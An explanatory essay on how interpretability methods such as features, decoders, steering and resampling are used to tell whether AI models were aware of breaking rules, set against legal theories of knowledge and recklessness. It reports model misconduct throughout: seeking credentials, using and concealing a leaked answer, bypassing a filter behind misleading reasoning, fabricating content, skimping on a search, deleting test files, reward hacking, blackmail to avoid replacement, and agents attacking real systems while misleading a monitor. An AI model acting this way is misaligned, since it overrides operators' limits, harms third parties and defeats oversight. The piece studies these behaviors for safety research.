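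A *natural-language decoder* is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in English. Anthropic calls its version an activation verbalizer. A decoder can express a complicated idea that no single feature captures, such as worry about a penalty for deleting a file. Although a decoder can invent details, Anthropic considers consistent mentions of a concept, especially at several points in the text, solid evidence that the model represents it. Consistency helps to rule out random errors, but not systematic ones such as a decoder's habit of describing unusual code as malicious.

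Like probes, features and decoders can respond to the topic of a text rather than to how the model represents its own conduct. When Anthropic monitored features during training, it had to discard cases where a feature was active only because the model was reading about a concept or writing fiction about it.

### What the tools found in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview applies these tools to cases in which early versions of the model did things they shouldn't have. The cases are not a random sample. The monitoring of training, for instance, started with runs in which a feature was unusually active and kept those with worrying behavior, so it can't show how often the same features are active when a model behaves well.

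In one case, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model told the user it lacked the credentials to sign, and the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched for credentials in increasingly sensitive parts of the system. Features related to security risks and unsafe code were active, and the decoder's descriptions included the word "risky". Anthropic found no clear evidence that the model knew its actions were wrong, only evidence that it knew they might be unsafe or cross a boundary.

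Under the Model Penal Code, this looks more like the awareness of a risk that recklessness requires than like knowledge. Features for persisting after failure were also active, and Anthropic speculates that the desire to achieve the user's goals outweighed the model's assessment of the risk, which would make this a case of outweighed awareness. But two features can be active together without pushing in opposite directions, and only an experiment, such as steering them, could show whether these did.

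The tools were more informative about the run in which the model came across an off-limits answer in a database, because they helped to establish when it became aware of what it had found. The answer turned up in a search that was too broad, and no worrying features were active as the model wrote the search, which suggests that it found the answer by accident. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active. Features for avoiding suspicion were active later, when the model chose a confidence interval that wouldn't look too precise. If this is right, the model did not knowingly break the rule when it saw the answer, but it then knowingly used the answer and hid that it had done so.

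Feature names can still mislead. When the model reasoned that it had seen the answer unintentionally, a feature for rationalizing theft was active. Anthropic takes this to suggest that the model regarded its explanation as a somewhat disingenuous excuse. But Anthropic also says the leak was unintentional. The feature may have been responding to the model's decision to use the answer, or just to its making excuses.

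In another case, the model had to delete some files as part of a change, but a mistake in the setup left it without a tool for deleting them, so it decided to empty them instead. As it considered this, the feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active. Anthropic treats the missing tool as an implied restriction that the model ignored. But the task called for getting rid of the files, and emptying them was a valid solution. If there was no such restriction, the model registered a wrong that it wasn't committing.

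False alarms like this affect how much we can learn from a feature in other runs. Let p be the share of runs in which an agent registers a prohibition, a the chance that the feature is active in those runs, and c the chance that it is active in the rest. When the feature is active, the probability that the agent registered a prohibition is

ap ÷ [ap + c(1 − p)]

To take invented numbers, if p is 0.1, a is 0.9 and c is 0.05, the probability is 0.09 ÷ 0.135, or about 67%. If c is 0.01 instead, it rises to about 91%. To use a feature as evidence of what the folder agent knew, we would need a rough estimate of c, which we can't get by collecting only suspicious cases.

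### Getting around a rule and thinking it wrong to do so

An automated safety check stopped Mythos Preview from putting a dangerous permissions setting into a script. The model accepted that the check was right, and a "policy violation" feature was active. It then planned a version of the script that left the user to add the setting. As it wrote this plan, features related to evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active, although none of these appeared in the text.

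The decoder's descriptions presented the workaround as a legitimate part of the task, and leaving the setting to the user as "the right call". Anyone who saw only the names of those features would probably conclude instead that the model knew it was misbehaving. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked that the model was getting around a check, but not a belief that doing so was wrong. The check blocked the workaround too, and the model then wrote a clean script.

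We already make this distinction with people. A locksmith letting a tenant back into her flat has to think about how to get past the lock, just as a burglar does, so we can't tell whether someone is doing wrong just from knowing that they are thinking about it.

How much this matters depends on the theory of blame. Volitionists can't blame an agent that registered the circumvention but thought it was justified. Quality-of-will theorists might, if treating the check as an obstacle showed disregard for the people it protected. The law would often be stricter than the volitionists, as it is with trespassers who know they have no permission. So evidence that an AI agent registered "this gets around the operator's restriction" could be enough to establish an analogue of legal knowledge but not to justify every kind of moral blame.

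The decoder's descriptions might reflect a sincere judgment that the workaround was acceptable, a rationalization, or a decoder error, so we also shouldn't assume they reveal the model's real opinion. In another early run, the model gave itself privileges it wasn't supposed to have and arranged for the traces to disappear. It wrote that removing them would keep later comparisons between files clean, which Anthropic calls technically plausible. The decoder's output described the removal as "cleanup to avoid detection". If that description was right, the model at least expected someone to object.

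### Awareness that the model doesn't put into words

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 looks for mismatches between the model's activations and its written reasoning. In one test, the instructions prohibited direct internet access, and a filter rejected the model's first attempt to fetch some data. The model wrote that it would check whether the network was reachable. Its next command was written to get past the filter, and the decoder described it as a deliberate bypass.

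The written reasoning was misleading here, but we hardly need the decoder to see that, because disguising a command to avoid a filter is already good evidence of knowing about the filter. The decoder is more useful in a case where a user asked about an image that was missing from the conversation. The model described the image in detail without any sign of confusion. It would have given the same answer if it had sincerely mistaken its invention for a real image, but the decoder repeatedly described the content as fabricated, which suggests the model registered that it was making things up.

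Written reasoning can also leave out an apparent motive. When asked to search a body of research exhaustively, Mythos 5 made a single query, declared there were no relevant papers and stopped. The decoder's descriptions mentioned running out of tokens, although 2.43 million remained. The model's visible text did not give a shortage of tokens as the reason for its decision.

But a decoder can also make a model look worse than it is. In a staged conversation about retraining, Mythos 5 calmly declined to consent and said it would not sabotage anything, but the decoder produced phrases about weighing sabotage. Anthropic warns against reading these phrases as the model's own position, because the conversation was about the model's autonomy and the phrases may reflect associations with that subject.

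Different tools often disagree, which makes their results less reassuring. Anthropic compared probes, decoders and follow-up questions as measures of whether Mythos 5 suspected it was being tested, and found them only weakly correlated. In tests built from real programming sessions, probe scores were similar to those from ordinary use, but scores on the other two measures were much higher. The tools may be measuring different aspects of awareness, or some of them may be inaccurate.

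Results conflicted in a similar way for a version of Mythos Preview that was told not to modify any test files. It deleted one, reasoning that removing a file was different from modifying it. The decoder found thoughts about grading at roughly 10% of the tokens. The sparse autoencoder showed no feature for grading, but it did show one for self-aware rule breaking as the model deleted the file. Anthropic trusts the decoder's evidence about grading and suspects that the autoencoder was too limited to represent the concept. That is reasonable, but it means a model may be aware of something even when a sparse autoencoder finds no sign of it.

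### Recognizing harm without refusing

Even if we correctly read "this is harmful" from a model's activations, we wouldn't know that the model was inclined to stop. Earlier researchers had found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in a model's activations as it reads a request. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same two directions while the model was writing its reply.

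They measured how closely the directions align using the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(v, w) = (v·w) ÷ (‖v‖‖w‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. In one model, the directions for harmfulness and refusal were close together in the middle layers and nearly at right angles in some later ones. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful without representing it as something to refuse. The same general structure appeared in five families of models.

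They also found that the harmfulness direction could be active while a model was writing harmful text, even if it was inactive when the model read the request. They describe this as the model knowing what it is producing but failing to turn that knowledge into a refusal. That may be too strong, because they found the direction by contrasting harmful replies with harmless ones. These differ in wording and subject as well as in whether a model would recognize them as harmful, so the direction could partly be tracking what the text is about.

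Registering harm is different from registering a prohibition. But if a model can recognize a harmful request without refusing it, even after heavy training on such requests, we shouldn't assume that representing a workplace rule gives an agent any tendency to obey it.

### The same problem in brain scans

Scientists have also tried to read legally important mental states from human brains. Vilares and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting the knowledge–recklessness distinction in the human brain*, scanned people as they decided whether to carry a suitcase through a checkpoint in an imaginary smuggling scenario. Participants sometimes knew that the suitcase contained contraband and sometimes knew only that it might. A machine-learning program could predict from the scans which situation a participant was in, but its success depended on how large the risks were and how much information participants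 had about them.

The method is much like training a probe, with labels based on what the experimenters had let participants know. But knowing that a suitcase contains contraband also differs from suspecting it in how uncertain the decision feels, so the program might have detected the uncertainty rather than the knowledge. Success in a laboratory, where the correct answer is known, also doesn't show that the program would work on a real smuggler with much more at stake.

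A court couldn't use such a scan to find out what a defendant knew last March, because the scan would show only the defendant's brain today. With an AI system, if the operator has saved the model and the full text of a run, researchers can feed the text back through the model and recover very nearly the activations it had when it opened the folder. They can repeat this when better tools become available. But nobody has an independent record of what the folder agent knew to check the tools against. Vilares and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning the mental states themselves.

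## Testing whether the registered prohibition affected what the model did

Once researchers are satisfied that the folder agent registered the prohibition, they have to change something and let the agent act again to find out whether registering it affected what the agent did. If they alter only the pattern, any reliable change in how often the agent opens the folder is due to the pattern.

### What researchers can change

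*Steering* means adding or subtracting a direction in a model's internal activity to see how its behavior changes. If h is the model's activations at some layer and v is the direction for "forbidden", with length 1, steering replaces h with

h + s·v

A positive s strengthens the pattern and a negative s weakens it. Researchers usually apply the same change at every token, which also disturbs the model at tokens where the pattern is irrelevant. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) also used gentler versions. A *cap* lowers v·h only when it exceeds a chosen level, and a *floor* raises it only when it falls below one. To erase the direction entirely, researchers subtract (v·h)v from h.

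*Resampling* means re-running a model from a chosen point in a transcript, often after an edit, to see whether it acts differently. A single re-run shows little because software usually picks tokens partly at random. Researchers might cut off the folder agent's transcript just before the agent opens the folder, have the model continue from there a hundred times, and then do the same with a sentence about the prohibition removed.

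Researchers can also change the agent's evidence, for example by telling it that nobody will check. This doesn't require access to the activations, but it probably changes many patterns at once.

Suppose the agent opens the folder in 60 of 100 unaltered re-runs. The table uses invented numbers to show what we would expect from steering in each case.

| Awareness | Weaken the pattern | Strengthen the pattern |
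|---|---|---|
| Outweighed | Opens the folder more often (85) | Opens it less often (20) |
| Idle | No change (60) | Often no change, but a strong enough push might have an effect |
| Exploited | Opens it less often (35), or hides the reading less well | Opens it more often (80), or hides the reading better |

Weakening the pattern tests what it contributed at its original strength, whereas strengthening it tests what the agent would do if the pattern were stronger. A pattern could stop the agent at three times its original strength even though it made no difference in the original run. The agent's awareness would then have had no effect on what it did, but the result would suggest that the system can react to the pattern. That is only weak evidence of the reactivity that Fischer and Ravizza require, because changing an agent's activations isn't the same as giving it a better reason.

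### A feature that both suggests an act and counts against it

Anthropic speculated that when Mythos Preview searched for credentials, its wish to achieve the user's goal outweighed its assessment of the risk. If the "unsafe and risky code" feature only discouraged the search, but too weakly to prevent it, weakening the feature should have made the model search more often.

When Anthropic weakened the feature and resampled the transcript, the search became less common. The model carried on by ordinary means and didn't consider looking for secrets inside running programs. Strengthening the feature also made the search less common, but because the model often stopped, described the task as unsafe and refused to continue. This happened at strengths well below those that made its output incoherent.

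In some other settings, moderately strengthening the feature made the misconduct *more* common, and refusals took over only at higher strengths. Anthropic's explanation is that the feature carries both the idea of the risky act and a negative association with it. A small increase makes the idea more salient, so the model is more likely to act on it. A large increase also triggers refusal, which can override that tendency.

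Anthropic also compared the feature with its emotion vectors, directions it found by contrasting activations on stories about characters feeling different emotions. The ten most similar vectors were all for negative, high-arousal emotions, with "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged" at the top. This fits the explanation, but the resemblance is slight, since even those three had a cosine similarity of only 0.13.

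Thoughts can play both roles in people too. A cashier who thinks "I could take a twenty and nobody would notice" has thought of a way to steal and also of something that makes it wrong. A cashier who never has the thought won't steal that way, but hasn't resisted any temptation.

This makes "it knew" ambiguous. It could mean that the model had the idea of a risky act, that it treated the risk as a reason against the act, or both. In the credential search, the feature did affect the model's behavior, but at its original strength it seems to have done more to suggest the search than to prevent it. It would therefore be at least partly wrong to infer, just from the feature being active, that the model had an objection to the search and overrode it.

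The experiment still leaves outweighed awareness possible, because steering the feature changes the idea of the technique and the disapproval attached to it together. To separate them, researchers would need to find a direction for each and weaken only the one for disapproval. If the search then became more common, the disapproval had been suppressing it.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, give a clearer example of information helping a model to break the rules. They rewarded models for passing incomplete tests on programming tasks. One trick was to submit an object that counts as equal to anything the test compares it with. At training step 40, a model used the trick and thought its solution was correct. At step 80 it was unsure. At step 140 it wrote that this was "not solving the problem", but that the tests would accept it, and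 submitted it anyway.

Beigi and colleagues looked for activation directions representing whether a solution was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how to exploit the difference. Removing all three directions reduced cheating while largely preserving the model's ability to program. At least some of this information therefore helped the model cheat, as exploited awareness requires. But because they removed the directions together, the result doesn't show that knowing a solution was wrong helped the model cheat. The whole effect could have come from removing its knowledge of what the tests would accept.

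### Stopping to think

Anthropic also studied destructive actions, such as deleting files without being asked or overwriting another developer's work. It took real transcripts from internal use, cut them off just before the destructive action, and resampled what came next. An earlier version of Mythos Preview was generally less likely to take the destructive action if it reasoned in writing first, seemingly because reasoning made the risks more salient.

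Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model reason less and do more damage. Steering towards "frustration" or "paranoia" had the opposite effect, as did steering towards personality traits such as "perfectionist" and "cautious". In unsteered runs, the positive emotion vectors were also more active, and the negative ones less active, before destructive actions. These results don't show that the model feels anything, but Anthropic suggests that positive emotion vectors push it to act immediately, while negative ones push it to stop and consider the risks.

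These results suggest that whether a model's awareness affects what it does can depend on whether it reasons before acting. A model might represent a command as destructive and run it at once, even though it would have held back after a few sentences of reasoning. A capacity theorist could say that it should have paused. Zimmerman would be less likely to blame it, because it never decided to go ahead despite the danger. Deliberation doesn't always help, since the agents in Lee and colleagues' tests often reasoned their way to exceptions that didn't apply.

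### When something else outweighs the objection

If an objection is outweighed, it should still count for something when the model goes ahead. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, tested this with choices in which a model could keep its goal only by doing harm. They first had the model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, compare the goals with one another and the harms with one another, which gave each goal a score for importance and each harm a score for severity. They then used the scores to predict its choices. In simplified form, the prediction is

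d = a + b × (importance of the goal) − c × (severity of the harm)

where a, b and c are numbers to fit, and the probability of choosing harm is 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵈ). Suppose, with invented numbers, that d is −1, which gives a probability of about 27%. A more important goal that adds 2 to d raises the probability to about 73%. A more severe harm that then subtracts 1 brings it down to 50%.

This additive rule explained over half of the variation in d across conflicts that Jaipersaud and Creager had not used to fit it. So severity tended to count against the harmful option even when the goal was important enough for the model to choose it. This is good behavioral evidence of outweighing. However, it comes from one model answering short questions with a single token, and the questions were about harms, not rules.

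Changing the evidence an agent sees can have an even larger effect. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that 94% of agents broke a rule after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted in a shared record, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule in every case. Learning how to cheat may explain part of the increase, since an anonymous example of a working cheat raised cheating among agents working alone from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60.

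The accepted cheat may have convinced agents that the rule didn't really apply, in which case they were mistaken about what they were allowed to do. Or they may have thought it still applied but cared less about following it. The difference matters for blame, but we can't tell from the percentages alone which happened.

### The belief-action gap

Agents sometimes act against what they represent even when nobody has given them a competing goal. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a game on a 9 × 9 grid. The agent, running on the model gpt-oss-20b, has to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step it sees the whole grid as text and moves left, right, up or down.

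They trained probes to estimate what the agent represented about its position, the key and the door. They then estimated how much it valued each situation from the moves it chose. The *belief-action gap* is the expected value of the best move, given what the probes found, minus the expected value of the move the agent made:

R = maxₐ′ E[value after a′] − E[value after a]

Here a is the agent's actual move and a′ ranges over all the moves it could have made. Suppose the probes give an 80% chance that the agent represents itself as being in square A and a 20% chance that it represents itself as being in square B. To keep things simple, consider only two moves, with these invented values:

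| Move | Value from A | Value from B | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 3 | 0 | 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.4 |
| Left | 1 | 2 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 |

If the agent goes up, the gap is 0. If it goes left, the gap is 2.4 − 1.2 = 1.2.

Across 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when Okcu and colleagues made the agent choose immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned. The probes identified the agent's exact position less often after reasoning, with accuracy on new cases falling from 34.8% to 13.1%, so the improvement didn't seem to come from a clearer idea of where it was. In three cases where the agent walked into a wall, it correctly reported that the way was blocked when asked about the same position.

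However, the size of the gap depends on rough estimates. The estimated values predicted only 29.2% of the agent's moves in new cases before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. Some moves that appear to go against the agent's beliefs could instead reflect errors in estimating the agent's goals. Walking into a wall also breaks no rule, so the game can at best model how a prohibition could be present and fail to guide an act.

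Okcu and colleagues then tried to control the agent's choice by editing its activations where a probe could detect how decided it was. Steering towards a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than an equally large push in a random direction. Editing the agent's written reasoning worked much better. When they added a sentence saying that its second choice was correct, the agent usually switched. It did so 62.5% of the time even when it had been at least 95% confident in its original move.

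Okcu and colleagues caution that their results show only that these particular edits didn't reliably control the action. The activations in that place may still have affected the choice. When the researchers replaced all the activations in a window of up to 12 tokens with those from a different decision, the agent made the other decision's move in 20.8% of cases. So the window did contain information that could affect the move, but the narrower edits failed to change the move in the right way.

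### A representation with almost no effect

The best example of something like an idle representation concerns a model's own uncertainty. The *entropy* of a model's output measures how widely it spreads its bets about the next token. If pᵢ is the probability of token i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The entropy of a model's next-token predictions is 0 when one token gets all the probability and higher when many tokens are plausible. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found patterns in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that closely tracked this entropy. They then steered the model towards patterns associated with entropies from 0 to 0.93. The actual entropy moved by only 0.04 in chats and 0.06 on web text. If the patterns had controlled entropy, it should have moved by about 0.93.

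They also found a representation of how surprising the latest token was, and steering that one did change the entropy. This makes the first result more convincing, because it shows that steering can affect entropy in this model. The comparison isn't exact, since they steered a smaller range of layers in the first test.

Even here, "idle" needs qualifying, because the entropy pattern barely affects entropy but could affect something else. Similarly, pushing up the needle on a car's fuel gauge doesn't put any fuel in the tank, but it might change where the driver stops.

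### Why finding no effect doesn't show that awareness was idle

If weakening the folder agent's pattern changes nothing, the model may still have a second copy of the information or another route to the folder. Several experiments suggest other ways such a null result can mislead.

A model may correct for the steering. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered models towards irrelevant topics while they answered questions. Llama-3.3-70B, steered towards body positions while answering a question about calculating probabilities, began writing about standing and sitting, wrote that it had made a mistake, and returned to the mathematics. It recovered openly like this in 3.8% of responses, and four smaller models did so in under 1%. Telling it to watch for going off topic raised its rate to 14.8%. If a model can similarly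 compensate for a weakened "forbidden" pattern, its behavior might not change even though the pattern normally affects it. The low rates suggest that this won't explain most null results.

An edit may also be too unnatural to work. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied a scenario in which models sometimes blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. The researchers inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns into the models' reasoning. Sentences written by hand or taken from other transcripts had little effect on average. Sentences obtained by resampling the model itself at that point had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. A researcher who had tried only the handwritten sentences might have concluded that ethical considerations didn't matter to these models.

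After a sentence is deleted, the model may express the same idea a few lines later, so Macar and colleagues kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the rest of the reasoning. Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after a few attempts, and the models' decisions hardly changed. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more effect. This is fairly strong evidence that the *statements* about survival had little effect on the decisions, but the models could still have represented the threat of replacement in their activations.

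An influence may also be spread across too many steps for one deletion to reveal it. In another experiment by Macar and colleagues, a hint changed a model's answers to multiple-choice questions without appearing in its reasoning. When they copied longer and longer portions of that reasoning into a prompt with no hint, the model became steadily more likely to give the hinted answer. Usually, no single sentence accounted for the change. Awareness of a prohibition could similarly have a slight effect on many steps before the agent opens the folder.

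The timing of the erasure also matters. In the grid game, the agent's preferred move typically settled about halfway through its reasoning. If researchers erase the "forbidden" pattern just before the agent opens the folder, they may miss its effect on a decision the agent has already made.

Finally, a test may have too few runs to detect an effect. Prasad and colleagues found that a prompt about validity made no difference on average to how often Kimi K2.5 cheated. But the 95% confidence interval ran from a 5.7 percentage point decrease to a 5.7 point increase, so the prompt could have had a modest effect in either direction.

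A null result would be much more convincing if the same edit changed the agent's behavior in other runs. Researchers could look for runs in which the folder agent stays out of the folder and check that weakening the pattern makes it go in. If the same edit, at several strengths and starting before the agent decides, makes no difference in the run under investigation, then the agent's awareness of the prohibition probably didn't affect what it did in that run. The runs in which the edit works would also show that the agent can act on the prohibition, which matters to anyone who thinks blame depends on what it could have done.

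Positive results need checking as well. Meek and colleagues report that their steering methods substantially reduced cheating. One method pushed a model towards the activations it had when it cited a list of principles against cheating. When they translated the steering direction into words, the top results included "compliance" and "refuse". The steering may therefore have pushed the model directly towards refusing, without first making it more aware of the rule. So the result doesn't establish that making a model more aware of a rule makes it more likely to obey.

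### What a prohibition changes in training

A prohibition that doesn't stop an act can still affect what a model learns from it. The evidence comes from *inoculation prompting*, in which developers request or permit an unwanted behavior during training so that the model is less likely to show it later. In *Inoculation Prompting*, a study with several authors from Anthropic, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on programming solutions that passed one visible test by cheating. When the training prompts asked for code that would pass only that test, the model later cheated less on ordinary prompts than when it was trained on the same solutions without the request. Unrelated instructions worked much less well, so the effect depended on what the prompts said.

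In that study, the model learned from examples the researchers supplied. Another 2025 study from Anthropic, led by Monte MacDiarmid, used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training reinforces whatever scores well. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that models in this study that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to misbehave in other ways, including by sabotaging safety research. When the training prompt presented cheating as acceptable, the models still learned to cheat, but they did not go on to misbehave more widely.

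Jose and Stastny found the same thing with Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on programming problems with incorrect tests, and by the end nearly all its solutions cheated. They then tested whether it would, for example, blackmail someone to block a new monitoring system or frame a colleague for a legal violation. Without the permission, learning to cheat made the model behave worse on these tests, but with it the model behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat.

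The likely explanation is that models already associate cheating with being a bad character, so reinforcing forbidden cheating also reinforces that character, while permitting the cheating weakens the connection. If so, the prohibition affected what kind of agent the model became, even though it didn't stop the model from cheating.

A model's stated opinion of the norm may not have the same effect. Jose and Stastny also trained a model on about 56,000 artificial documents presenting cheating as compatible with good behavior. The model then described cheating favorably, even when challenged, but after learning to cheat it became more misaligned than a model that hadn't been trained on the documents. A model's statements about whether an act is wrong can therefore be a poor guide to what it will learn from doing it.

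The protection that permission gives is also uncertain. Jose and Stastny note that another group tried to repeat the result and found no measurable benefit. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that models trained on examples with inoculation prompts could behave well on standard questions but badly when a prompt resembled the one used in training, even if the new prompt had the opposite meaning. This suggests that some of the bad behavior had become tied to a kind of prompt rather than disappearing. The problem was smaller, but still present, when the training examples included reasoning or came from the model itself.

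None of this makes the folder agent more to blame for opening the folder, since what a model learns afterwards can't change what it did. The agent's weights don't change during the job, so the act can shape its character only if a developer later trains on the transcript. The developer would then have a reason to care about an idle pattern. Anthropic raised the concern that rewarding Mythos Preview for emptying the files it couldn't delete could teach the model to ignore restrictions it represents as morally binding.

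## Incidents of 2026 and what the models knew

In 2026, AI agents broke into real organizations' systems while taking cybersecurity tests, and investigators tried to work out what the agents had known. Four of the incidents involved Claude models, and Anthropic studied three of these in depth by questioning the models, re-running edited transcripts and reading activations. In the most serious case, the dispute is over a fact rather than a rule. The model wrote that attacking a real system would be wrong, but kept saying that the systems it attacked weren't real.

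### How Claude Mythos 5 reached the real internet

Mythos 5 was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt said the exercise was a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. The prompt didn't say which systems the model was allowed to attack.

The model soon reached the real internet. It set out to publish a harmful package on PyPI, the public repository where programmers get most Python software, so that the fictional target would install it. It spent most of the run trying to open an account, and at one point looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that check new packages. One system leaked its credentials, which the model used to get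 into a company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

Early in the run, the model wrote that PyPI's protection against automated sign-ups "smells like the REAL internet". It then wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not okay, but concluded fairly confidently that the internet was simulated. After that, it explained away most signs that the internet was real. For example, when the security companies' scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

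When Anthropic first described the incidents on July 30, it accepted this explanation and reported that Claude had treated real systems as part of the exercise because of what the prompt said. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) likewise described Mythos 5 as "believing it was part of a simulation". Anthropic withdrew this explanation in September. It said it should not have drawn such firm conclusions about the model's beliefs from the model's statements alone, and that the model's reasoning had been biased towards calling the internet simulated. But it found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading.

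The model's explanation also misled an automated monitor, which flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When researchers removed the written reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

### What Mythos 5 seems to have believed

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognize the evidence by showing separate instances of the model each output from the run in isolation. These instances classified 79% of the outputs as signs of a real system. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly treated the output as a sign of a real system in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It treated the output as part of the simulation in 72% and didn't address the question in the remaining 27%.

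The gap between 79% and 1% probably overstates the bias. The separate instances were asked directly, whereas the original model had to raise the question itself. They also hadn't read a prompt saying that everything was simulated. Someone who has read that prompt should expect realistic outputs, because designers of simulations aim for realism.

But the prompt can justify only so much confidence. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the prompt made a simulation 99% likely, and that a real system was four times as likely as a simulated one to produce each output. After three such outputs, the probability of a real system would be 64 ÷ (64 + 99), or about 39%. After a fourth, it would be 256 ÷ (256 + 99), or about 72%. This calculation overstates the case against the model because it treats the outputs as independent, when one very good simulation could explain them all. Even so, the model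 became more sure that it was in a simulation as the evidence accumulated, when it should have become less sure.

Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to uploading the package, the model acknowledged a possible real-world impact in about 88% of its answers. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. It then jumped to about 40% after the software condensed the earlier transcript to save space, which suggests that the model's answers depended heavily on how much of its earlier reasoning it could still see.

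The model's answers also varied with factors unrelated to the evidence. When the question came as a private note that operators wouldn't read, the model admitted possible harm 27% of the time, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic takes this to suggest that the model suppresses such concerns when communicating with people, though it cautions that the effect isn't large. When the model did admit some chance of harm, researchers asked why it was going ahead. In 56% of cases it fell back on saying that the environment was certainly simulated, and in only 7% did it stop or scale back. In one exchange, it first put the chance that its target was real at 5%. After someone pointed out what that figure implied, it called the 5% "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2% or less, though it had no new evidence.

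The activations also showed some signs of doubt. In 234 actions, the model's reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated. In 44 of these (19%), the natural-language decoder described something as real, although the surrounding text did not. Another tool, which compares activations with those that typically come before a given word, found patterns for words like "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched control.

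Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggestive that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its internal state. "Real" is also ambiguous. One of the decoder's outputs described a real checkout page having loaded, which could mean only that the page was working. To interpret the 19%, we would want to know how often the decoder produces such descriptions when a model is in a simulation and has no doubt that it is in one.

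### Whether the belief made a difference

Anthropic then edited the transcript and resampled what the model did next. The first two rows below cover the moment when the model was about to commit to the upload. The scope reminders, which told the model to interact only with systems named in its task, appeared near harmful actions in the transcript.

| What the model saw | What happened in the replays |
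|---|---|
| Stronger cues that the internet was real | The model said the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%. The rate of out-of-bounds actions stayed near 45%. |
| One line stating outright that the host was live and not a replica | The planned upload fell to 0%, though the model looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays. |
| A reminder of scope immediately before its next action | The model stopped in 90% of replays. |
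| The same reminder three turns earlier | The model stopped in 40% of replays. |
| No reminder | The model never stopped. |

The model's belief about the internet seems to have had some effect on its actions, since otherwise the line in the second row shouldn't have stopped the upload. In the first row, though, the belief appears to have had no effect, because the model's actions hardly changed even when its statements about the internet changed a great deal. In one replay, it wrote that it was looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation, "proceeding regardless".

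The model may have gone ahead unless it was practically certain of harming someone, which would reconcile the two results. Suppose an agent proceeds if it puts the chance that its target is real below 95%. Raising its estimate from 10% to 80% will change what it says but not what it does, while raising it to 99% will stop it. The agent's belief then affects what it does, but the agent gives far too little weight to the risk, like a driver who would brake only if he were certain that the shape in the road was a child.

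Alternatively, the cues may have led the model to say that the internet might be real without leading it to conclude that anyone might get hurt. After some replays, researchers asked the model whether its actions might affect real people or systems. It acknowledged that they might in 17% of replays with the cues and 10% without them, and the error bars overlapped. These figures combine two points in the transcript, so they aren't directly comparable with the 88%, but they suggest that this happened often. If so, the experiment is weaker evidence that awareness of *harm* had no influence, because that awareness may not have increased much.

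The line in the second row may also have worked because it was blunt and recent, rather than because of the facts it contained. The scope reminder lost more than half its effect within three turns, although the model presumably still had it in memory. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model's own continuing activity overrides what it has read. A useful test would be to tell the model a few turns earlier that the host was live. If it then resumed the upload, that would be reason to think it had the information but had stopped using it.

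In a later simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. In every one of those runs, it said, correctly, that either the whole environment or the people in it were fake. This is equally consistent with the model needing that belief in order to act and with it producing the belief as an excuse once it is inclined to act.

### A sincere, motivated or half-hearted mistake

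Suppose first that Mythos 5 sincerely believed it was in a simulation, but would have uploaded the package anyway. It would resemble Bill, the hunter who mistook his enemy for a deer. Aquinas would not excuse the model, because it acted *in* ignorance and not *from* it. Hartman excuses Bill, but only because Bill had very good reason to think he was shooting at a deer. The model had good reason to trust the prompt at first, but much less after many hours on the real internet. A capacity theorist could therefore blame the model for failing to recognize evidence that other instances of it recognized. A volitionist could not, unless the model had earlier done something it knew was wrong.

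The model may instead have held the belief partly because it allowed the task to continue. Such a motivated belief would be a poor excuse, for the same reason that the bookkeeper's ignorance is if he avoided thinking about the suspicious entries. The model's growing confidence after it committed to the plan supports this interpretation, as does its habit of lowering its estimate when someone pointed out what the estimate implied. Calling this wilful blindness in the legal sense would still be a stretch, because never running a test isn't the same as deciding not to run one.

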